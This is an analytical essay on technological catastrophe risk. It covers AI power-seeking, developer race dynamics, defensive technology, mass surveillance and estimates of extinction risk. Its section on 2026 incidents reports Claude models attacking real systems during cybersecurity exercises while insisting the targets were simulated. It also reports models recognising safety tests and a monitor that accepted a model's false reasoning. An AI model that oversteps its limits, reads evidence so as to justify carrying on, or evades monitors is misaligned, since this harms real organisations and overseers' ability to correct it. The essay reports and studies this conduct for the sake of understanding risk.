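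The next step in the argument is that power is useful for almost any aim. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess would both do better with more money and computers, and neither could succeed if somebody switched it off. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among ten others. If its aims ranked the eleven outcomes at random, shutdown would rank first one time in eleven, so about 91 per cent of possible aims would favour staying on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind.

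The calculation shows that an agent could resist people without hating them or enjoying power. But it assumes that aims are random and that the agent always does whatever serves them best. Training is meant to produce particular aims, including a willingness to be corrected, and today's models are often inconsistent. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that a capable system would probably seek power if its aims were badly wrong, but it does not show how likely training is to produce such a system.

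The last part of the argument is that people would fail to correct the problem in time. A system that knew people would retrain it might behave well until they could no longer do so. Tests offer less protection than they seem to if a model can recognise them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests, according to Amodei, and another model behaved worse after researchers altered its inner workings to make it believe nobody was testing it.

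Nielsen answers two common objections. The first is that people would not build machines with their own drives or give them much power. He thinks they will, because independent agents are more profitable, and people already let automatic systems trade shares. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, partly because of such trading. The second objection is that people could switch a dangerous system off. Nielsen compares this to switching off Facebook, which would be hard even if most people agreed that it did more harm than good, because so many businesses and powerful people depend on it.

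The flash crash is also an example of successful correction. Prices recovered most of their losses the same day, after an automatic five-second pause in one important market helped stop the fall. The trading programs could not resist the pause or prepare for it. A system that could do both would be much harder to stop, and people might have only one chance to do so.

### What the models did in 2026

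In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. Anthropic had at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, but it later decided that it had accepted those statements too readily.

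The company now blames two faults. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which insisted it was in a simulation despite clear signs it was not. Other copies of the model, shown the same signs separately, were much more likely to recognise them as real. When researchers reran the episode with stronger hints, Mythos 5 usually continued and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable.

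A different model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but in most reruns it kept going. Anthropic therefore thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

In its assessment, Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the situation was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

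The incidents support some parts of the loss-of-control argument better than others. They show that a capable model can do serious things its developer did not intend, and can keep doing them for a long time (each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours). Mythos 5 also looked for money to pay for something it needed, a small case of seeking resources as a means to an end. It did this to complete its assigned task, so its behavior was reckless but still some way from pursuing an agenda of its own.

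People corrected the problem, but slowly. One of the four incidents took place in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its pre-release tests had not revealed faults this serious. When Anthropic tried a newer monitoring system on the old records, the system missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other safeguards, which Anthropic uses in its public products but had turned off for the exercises, would have blocked most of the attacks.

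The faulty set-up does not explain every incident. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a separate exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a breakout by several of its models nine days earlier. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic that summer to join METR, considers this the more severe case and attributes Anthropic's milder record partly to luck in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

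None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent less severe misalignment from causing a catastrophe. But the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

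METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the training, and called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but did not ask for any cuts.

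Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. Better versions of the same training might keep later models safe if good training had made these models safe. But if the models are safe because they are weak, each improvement reduces that protection, and METR estimates that the improvements are coming faster.

### Is catastrophe the default?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but it gave them tastes that used to lead to children, such as a liking for sex and sugar, rather than a desire for as many children as possible. People then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. By the same reasoning,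 a model trained to be helpful might come to want something only loosely connected to helpfulness, and a very powerful one might pursue it in ways that people could not survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers can learn from mistakes with systems too weak to take over, but that their methods must then work on the first try with a system that is strong enough. This is their best point, and METR's review illustrates it, because a model that is harmless only because it is weak provides little evidence about a stronger one. The comparison with evolution is less convincing. Developers can inspect a model and retrain it if it learns the wrong goals, though not yet very well, and evolution had no way to do either with people. Language models also learn a great deal from human writing about what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can know what people value without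 caring about it. That is true, but it doesn't establish how often training produces a system that does care.

Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He has seen many neat theories about AI turn out wrong, and says this one assumes that a model pursues a single goal with complete consistency. In his experience, models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and later training mostly selects among them. He still worries that a model might act out AI rebellions from the science fiction it was trained on, or follow a moral principle to the point of killing people. It might also conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat everyone else to win.

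The video game scenario seemed the most far-fetched of these in January 2026. By September, one of Anthropic's models had attacked real systems while claiming they were simulated, and the company was explaining why. So far the evidence fits Amodei's picture of strange and varied failures better than the picture of a machine patiently planning a takeover. It does not establish his further view that the odds are good if people are careful. He has a commercial interest in that view, and it gets little support from METR's finding that the main protection was the AI systems' weakness.

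Others doubt that dangerous aims will arise at all. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Machines, unlike humans, do not descend from apes that competed for status. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but it does not address the argument about shutdown, in which an agent with no urge to dominate resists being turned off only because it could not then finish its work.

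*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives a stronger reason for doubt. A system that took its instructions too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail at unimportant jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The 2026 incidents partly support this, since serious faults were discovered while the damage was still limited. But the usual checks had missed those faults, which were discovered because models had already reached real organizations. The argument is also weaker for a system that behaves well because it knows it is still being tested.

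Nielsen thinks the whole dispute gets too much attention. He calls an AI takeover the "most discussed instance" of the vulnerable world hypothesis, one case of a wider danger from powerful technology. As in his case against alignment work, he worries more about the power AI gives whoever uses it than about people losing control of it, though he does not deny that they might. He complains that many people dismiss every other danger from AI because they find a takeover implausible.

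Nielsen is right that someone can reject the takeover story and still have good reason to fear AI. But loss of control differs in practice from the other dangers, and treating it as one case among many hides this. Governments can keep a weapon from terrorists by guarding materials and restricting knowledge. Neither measure does much about an AI system that already has the knowledge and may be helping to run the laboratory. A trustworthy AI system, however, might help people against the other dangers. Control would not be enough for safety, but without it most of the other protections would also be in doubt.

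### Why developers go ahead

Some of the people building advanced AI say openly that it might kill everyone. A simple model helps to explain why they continue. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race to build a powerful system now or wait until they know how to make it safe. The market is worth 100. If both wait, or both race, they share it equally. If only one races, it takes everything. Any racing brings a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys the market and costs each of them a further 100. The table gives the average result for A, then for B:

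| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | −10, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, −10 | 35, 35 |

If B waits, A gets 80 by racing and 50 by waiting. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and loses 10 by waiting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 35 each, when they could have had 50 each and no risk of catastrophe if both had waited.

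Greater fear helps only if the developers trust each other. Suppose a catastrophe costs each developer 1,000 instead of 100. Racing alone now brings A an average loss of 10, so A prefers to wait as long as B waits. But if B races, A loses 100 on average by waiting and only 55 by racing, because the risk is the same either way and racing gives A a share of the market. Even a developer who greatly fears AI can therefore have a reason to race. That reason would be weaker if A's joining the race made a catastrophe more likely, so it is convenient for a developer to believe that somebody else will build it anyway.

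The table also leaves out the losses of people who own no part of either company. A catastrophe would kill such people, and a developer who counted their losses would need much stronger grounds for racing.

Similar arithmetic applies to Bostrom's Manhattan Project example, with its 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere. Suppose the scientists think waiting would give Hitler a one-in-five chance of getting the bomb first, and that a Nazi monopoly would be a tenth as bad as the end of the world. The expected harm of waiting is then a fifth of a tenth, or 2 per cent, of the harm of the world ending, which is twice the expected harm of going ahead.

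The Manhattan Project is a warning that a race begun because of a rival can continue without one, once thousands of people have jobs in it and a government has paid for most of the work. By late 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and kept working after Germany surrendered.

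Disagreement about the risk increases the danger, because the least worried developer is the first to release a system. Suppose ten companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 65 per cent. Even if only one company is mistaken, the other nine must persuade or stop it to prevent the release.

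Amodei defends taking part in the race by arguing that a responsible company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". He made this argument in an October 2026 exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its decision to drop a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei answered that the company needed flexibility, and listed safety measures that had cost it money, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

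A company that promises to stop alone gets −10 in the payoff table, so it is not surprising that Anthropic withdrew the promise. The table also shows the weakness in Amodei's defence, which is that a race to the top makes the world safer only if rivals copy the safety measures faster than they respond to the extra competition. In his favour, other companies have adopted parts of Anthropic's training method. Benton thinks competition is having the stronger effect, and that it pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because they have too much to lose by falling behind.

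Real developers are slightly less trapped than A and B, because they talk to each other, they play the game more than once, and their own staff can embarrass them. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 9 September over the risk of human extinction, and how the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown within days. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to make it safer.

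Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a company's good test results may only mean that its models learned in training to do well on the tests. Two developers who agreed to wait until their systems were safe would still have to agree on how to judge whether they were.

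## Whether protection can keep pace

If developers keep racing, the safety of everyone else depends partly on whether people can defend themselves against what AI makes possible. Defence has sometimes eliminated a threat completely. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, after the disease killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. But nuclear missiles have kept their advantage over missile defences for more than sixty years.

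### What gives one side the advantage

Cost explains much of the difference. A country that wants a missile shield has to pay for interceptors that can hit a warhead in space, while its enemy can add warheads and decoys for much less. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, argued in 1985 that a shield was worth building only if expanding it cost less than overcoming it. Nobody has yet built one that clearly passes this test against a large arsenal.

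A defence also has to reach people in time. In January 2020 Moderna's scientists settled on the design of a Covid vaccine two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year. In December, Britain became the first country to give people a fully tested Covid vaccine outside a trial. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

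Defence is much harder when a single failure would be catastrophic. A bank can tolerate a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks, because it can absorb the occasional fraud. But if one successful attack would devastate civilization, the same defence leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred attacks succeeds. Several defences that fail for different reasons do much better. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through one in a thousand, which cuts that chance to under 10 per cent.

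### Choosing what to speed up

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. As Bostrom points out, this could help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of inventions matters. Suppose a new weapon is due in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen. If the risk of disaster in between is 2 per cent a year, the total risk over those five years is nearly 10 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years and speeding up the defence by two would close the gap.

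Bostrom would discourage cheaper ways to enrich uranium and hesitate to speed up the development of machines that make DNA. He would put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. He admits that this would not solve the problem when the defence is far harder to invent than the weapon.

Tabarrok makes two good objections in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. First, people are bad at predicting what research will lead to, and nobody working on quantum mechanics in the 1920s could have classed it as dangerous or protective. Second, rules restrain only the people who obey them. A ban on laser enrichment would stop General Electric from making reactor fuel but might not stop North Korea from making bombs. He accepts researchers and funders avoiding obviously dangerous work, but he objects to governments enforcing such choices, because a government's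 mistake may last for decades and hold back protective technologies too.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version that relies less on bans. He called it d/acc, for defensive (or decentralized, or differential) acceleration. He wants people to build technologies that make attack harder without giving anyone much power over others, such as better vaccines, secure software, and power supplies that households can run themselves. He thinks Switzerland shows the benefit of easier defense, because its mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped it stay free without a powerful central ruler.

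This approach is attractive because it addresses both catastrophe and tyranny, but some of the best defences need central authority. For example, only a government can require an air filter in every school. Buterin also doubts that defence alone would be enough against superintelligence. In 2025 he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, which would require extensive central coordination.

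### Clean air and early warning

Cleaner indoor air is a good example of a defensive technology because it works against diseases nobody has identified yet. Filters and ventilation remove airborne germs, and ultraviolet light kills them. During a measles outbreak near Philadelphia in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found little or no benefit, probably because the children also infected each other on buses and at home.

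More recent evidence is similarly mixed. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Untreated air infected 35 per cent of them, compared with under 10 per cent for air piped on days when ultraviolet lamps were on. But a trial published in 2025 found no significant benefit from ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes on its main measure, and a reduction of about 12 per cent on another.

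Newer lamps use far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin or eyes, so they can shine on people directly. In a 2022 experiment, five of them cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 per cent. They also produce some ozone, which is harmful to breathe. There is much less evidence about how much illness they prevent in ordinary buildings.

The school trials suggest that coverage matters as much as the lamps. Suppose each infected person infects two others, and clean air prevents four-fifths of the infections in the buildings that have it. If half of all infections would otherwise happen in those buildings, each person still infects 1.2 others and the epidemic keeps growing, though more slowly. If three-quarters would, the figure falls to 0.8 and the epidemic dies out.

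The cost of protection would be large but familiar. Nielsen compares the problem to fire, on which Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014, or roughly $950 each. People limit the danger by building with fire-resistant materials, installing alarms and enforcing a building code, not by making matches safe. Nielsen also passes on an observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property. Ordinary buildings wouldn't need that much security, but the comparison suggests that a rich country could afford to secure its buildings if it were frightened enough, though a poor one would find it much harder.

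Early warning could come from metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, without a target chosen in advance. Suppose one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus when 1 per cent of a city is infected. Reading a billion fragments, which costs between one thousand and several thousand dollars, would turn up about a hundred from the virus. Reading ten times as many could find it when only 0.1 per cent were infected. If infections double every five days, that is about 17 days earlier. The extra time is useful only if somebody acts on the warning, and an unfamiliar sequence in sewage does not show how dangerous a virus is.

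### The test in computer security

Computer security is the best available test of whether defence can keep up, because AI already helps both sides and the results arrive quickly. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that greater effort on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. The table gives the average number per machine that attackers know about and can still use:

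| Share of flaws each side finds | If every machine gets the fixes | If 60 per cent of machines do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 350 |
| 90% | 90 | 414 |
| 99% | 10 | 402 |

If everybody installs the fixes, better tools for attackers and defenders nearly eliminate the danger. If 40 per cent of machines go without the fixes, the average machine becomes slightly less safe than before. The unfixed machines become much less safe, because the number of flaws attackers can use on each rises from 500 to 990.

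The search for software flaws has become much faster. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks.

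Much can go wrong between finding a software flaw and fixing it, as happened in October with PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. According to The Next Web, security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP after audits using OpenAI and Google models. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. A small team of maintainers had known about one of them for two years (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*).

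PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, four days after Amazon recorded an attempted attack. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how website operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) notes that many servers were running outdated versions. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

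The confirmed damage was smaller than many had feared. Arghire reported mass activity soon after the fixes came out, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass attacks several days later. The two reports may have counted different things, since probing a server is much easier than breaking into it. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that by 28 October hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. It is hard to tell, because the damage would be small whether the response worked or the threat was exaggerated.

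On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools, made for organizations to test their own security, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little, though for now they are easy to detect. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It is reassuring that existing defenses could have stopped most of these attacks, but the victims' failure to use them gives much less confidence in institutions. A week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which suggests it did not expect ordinary good practice to remain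 sufficient.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, explained in September why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt does it little harm. A defender's program has to change systems that people are using, and a bad change can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon wrote that a botched repair would look much like an attack to some company boards (quoted in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026)).

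AI might also make software that needs fewer repairs. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Such proofs used to be so laborious that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. A proof guarantees only the property it states, but it does so for every input within its stated limits, so an attacker cannot break that property by trying more of those inputs. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it does not protect against an employee giving away a password.

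### People and buildings are harder to patch

A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, and a phone can install it overnight, but many organizations take months to install fixes. Biological defences are slower at every stage. If a country installed air-cleaning equipment in 3 per cent of its buildings each year, it would take about 17 years to reach half of them. AI could quickly design a better germicidal lamp, but electricians would still need as long to install it.

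Clean air shares the main advantage of a proof, which is that it blocks a whole class of attacks in advance. The closest equivalent to a quick patch is the reusable respirator, the rubber mask that painters wear. Respirators cost around $30 each and keep for years, so a government could stockpile 50 million for essential workers for about $1.5 billion, and could hand them out within days if they were stored locally. Such defences have to be in place before an attack, when people are not yet frightened enough to pay for them.

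Markets alone will not supply enough of this protection. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because a crash quickly costs an airline a lot of money. By contrast, an office owner who cleans the building's air pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the workers would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Governments dealt with a similar problem in fire safety by making the building code compulsory.

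Defenders have one advantage against biological weapons that they lack in software. The software attackers Chismon describes learn within seconds whether something worked, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may never find out why it failed, as happened with Aum Shinrikyo. AI advice could reduce that advantage, though experiments with living things would still take time.

### Watching everyone

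Protective inventions might not arrive in time, and Bostrom thinks most other countermeasures are only partial. His general remedies are policing that stops small groups before they act and global governance strong enough to bind states. The world would need both, because a pandemic that killed billions could start in a single country that refused to police its citizens.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. He calculates that at a hypothetical price of about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its economic output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year.

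Accuracy could be a bigger problem than money. Suppose one in a million of the world's eight billion people is planning mass murder, and the system catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It would catch about 7,900 plotters and miss 80, any one of whom might be enough to cause a catastrophe. It would also accuse eight million innocent people, or about a thousand for each plotter it caught. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but this system would accuse ten times that many.

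Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever later took power could simply switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate, and showing officials only the information they need. He also thinks a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

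If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and the system prevents 90 per cent of it, the system reduces existential risk only if the risk of permanent tyranny it adds is less than 0.09 per cent a year, or about 9 per cent over a century. This calculation assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad and that all the catastrophes are existential. Nobody can estimate either risk well. Tabarrok expects a world government to crush dissent and doubts that it would pass such a test.

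Monitoring a few dangerous activities would restrict freedom much less than filming everybody at home. For example, a government can require companies that make DNA to check their orders, which involves far fewer people. Nielsen hopes that cryptography can protect privacy at the same time. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to process data without decrypting it, so a screening service could check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the order. Related methods might let an inspector confirm that a nuclear warhead is real without learning its design. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system this way.

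Targeted checks work only where a weapon depends on something scarce or traceable. They would be useless against Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass and metal. But nobody knows of a real weapon like that, and most known dangers depend on a limited number of laboratories, suppliers or computer centres. For those dangers, the case for watching everyone is weak. Strong global governance can also be narrow. The Montreal Protocol bound nearly every country to rules on one set of chemicals without creating a world government.

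### When the police are machines

AI makes universal surveillance both more practical and more dangerous because far fewer people would be needed to run it. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and some 189,000 informers, or roughly one for every 59 citizens. Watching the whole world that closely without AI would take more than 130 million people. AI could read the messages and watch the cameras with a small fraction of that number.

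Dictators also need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one leader. Developers might also build secret loyalties into AI systems, or keep the most capable systems for themselves.

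A world state policed by AI could last far longer than earlier tyrannies. Foreign armies defeated some of those, and others fell to revolts, mutinies or succession disputes. A world state would have no foreign enemies, its machine soldiers would not mutiny, and an AI system could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. So the rules about who can command AI police matter before anyone builds such a force. Requiring several institutions' consent to use the force makes it safer only if none of them can secretly retrain the AI.

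### Superintelligence as a way out

Some people hope that a well-aligned superintelligence would end the danger by inventing defences faster than anyone could invent attacks. To do this, it would have to find dangerous possibilities before careless or hostile people did, design protection against them, and get that protection built and installed worldwide. It would also have to prevent anyone from building a rival with worse aims, or be able to defeat one. If there were no defence against some weapon, the only protection would be to stop people from making it, which would again require surveillance.

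Nielsen doubts that aligning single systems is enough, because other people will build their own. He compares it to making one safe match, which does nothing about all the others. Armies will want systems without civilian restrictions, and some idealists will want systems with no information held back. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. He cites work in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to help much more with dangerous biology. He argues that systems with conflicting aims would multiply unless one organization with an aligned system rose to "totalitarian dominance".

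The comparison with matches goes too far. Anyone can make fire, but training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which a few governments could control for a while. Still, the NCSC's finding that attackers already use cheap open models supports his main point that such control does not last. How long it lasts could matter a great deal. If a dangerous ability reached open models a year after the leading companies had it, those companies' systems would have to find a defence, and everyone else would have to install it, within that year. That might be enough time to update most web browsers, and perhaps to make a vaccine, but not to refit every hospital.

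Nielsen also thinks that no civilization can solve this problem once and for all. Even machines that replaced humanity would face risks from the more powerful machines that came after them. He would rather people build up defences and institutions outside the AI companies than make everyone's safety depend more on the companies' systems. But those defences will need AI too, so work on making AI trustworthy would still be useful.

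Somebody would also have to direct an aligned superintelligence. If it obeyed one company's chief executive or one president, that person might be able to rule the world, and perfect alignment would make that rule more secure. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory provide the global control his hypothesis calls for without being legitimate. Splitting authority among several governments would make it harder to seize power, but each government could then block the system, perhaps when people had only hours to stop an attack.

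## What the probability estimates show

How much money or freedom people should give up for protection depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers can set a firm upper limit on natural risk because humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for a very long time. Estimates of human-made risk rest mostly on judgement, and well-informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more.

### The natural baseline

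If the chance of extinction is the same small number *μ* every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Humans have been around for at least 200,000 years. With a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the odds against lasting that long would have been about 500 million to one, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to find the yearly rates at which survival would have been unlikely (a one in ten chance) or almost impossible (one in a million):

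| Record of survival | Survival unlikely above | Survival almost impossible above |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, counting an older Moroccan fossil, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The lowest upper bound, 1 in 870,000 a year, comes to about 1 in 8,700 a century. It is the least secure, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years and only the genus survived. But high estimates from mammal fossils give a similar figure, about a 1 in 560,000 chance that a typical species dies out in a given year. Humans are also more numerous and widespread than most mammals.

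These ceilings cover only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilization might be fragile in ways that Stone Age bands were not. For example, aeroplanes can spread a natural disease, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

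The same method gives a much weaker result for nuclear weapons, because people have had them for only 81 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would have been 0.99⁸¹, or 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year it would have been 8 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year, 92 per cent. By the one-in-ten standard, the absence of a nuclear war over that period counts only against risks above about 2.8 per cent a year.

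Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 3 per cent. After 81 years without a nuclear war, that person should be 84 per cent confident in the lower figure. Someone who started out evenly split between 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent should be only 68 per cent confident in the lower figure. Survival is therefore decent evidence against a very high risk, but only weak evidence for a small risk over a moderate one. Near misses might provide more evidence, but nobody knows how close they came to causing a war.

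The risk has also changed over time. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk, even using the lower of Kennedy's odds. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were only his impression.

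### Nobody observes an extinction

People will find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous the world is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that this can make the past look safer than it was.

Suppose asteroids hit half of a thousand planets with early intelligent life, and nine-tenths of the planets they hit never produce scientists. Scientists then appear on the 500 planets that escaped and 50 that recovered. Only 9 per cent of these 550 planets show signs of an impact, so their scientists might conclude that impacts are rare, even though asteroids hit half of all the planets. Ćirković made an argument of this kind in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) and concluded that people tend to underestimate catastrophic risk.

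Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a long record limits this bias. Suppose early humans had faced a one in a thousand chance of extinction every year. The few lineages that survived to develop science would mostly have done so unusually fast, and would have perhaps a thousand years of history behind them rather than the 200,000 that humans have. In the simplest of their models, correcting for the bias raises the ceiling by less than a factor of two.

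Their reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every surviving species would then have a long history, however high the risk of extinction was. They find this implausible, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The mammal fossils are also reassuring, because scientists would be here to study most of those species whether or not the species had died out.

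For nuclear weapons, the bias matters only for wars that would have left nobody alive to observe them. A war that killed four-fifths of humanity would still leave more than a billion survivors who would know about it. The philosopher John Leslie argued that survival can be evidence, against the objection that nobody could have observed anything else. In his example, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty sharpshooters, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

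Others use observer selection to argue that humanity's end is near. The doomsday argument treats each person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity were going to last for millions of years, people today would be surprisingly early among them. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) concludes on these grounds that the yearly risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent, or about 18 per cent a century. The calculation uses no facts about weapons or AI. A farmer in 3000 BC could have reasoned the same way and wrongly feared an early end, so the argument is a poor guide to the danger from any particular technology.

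### Ord's table

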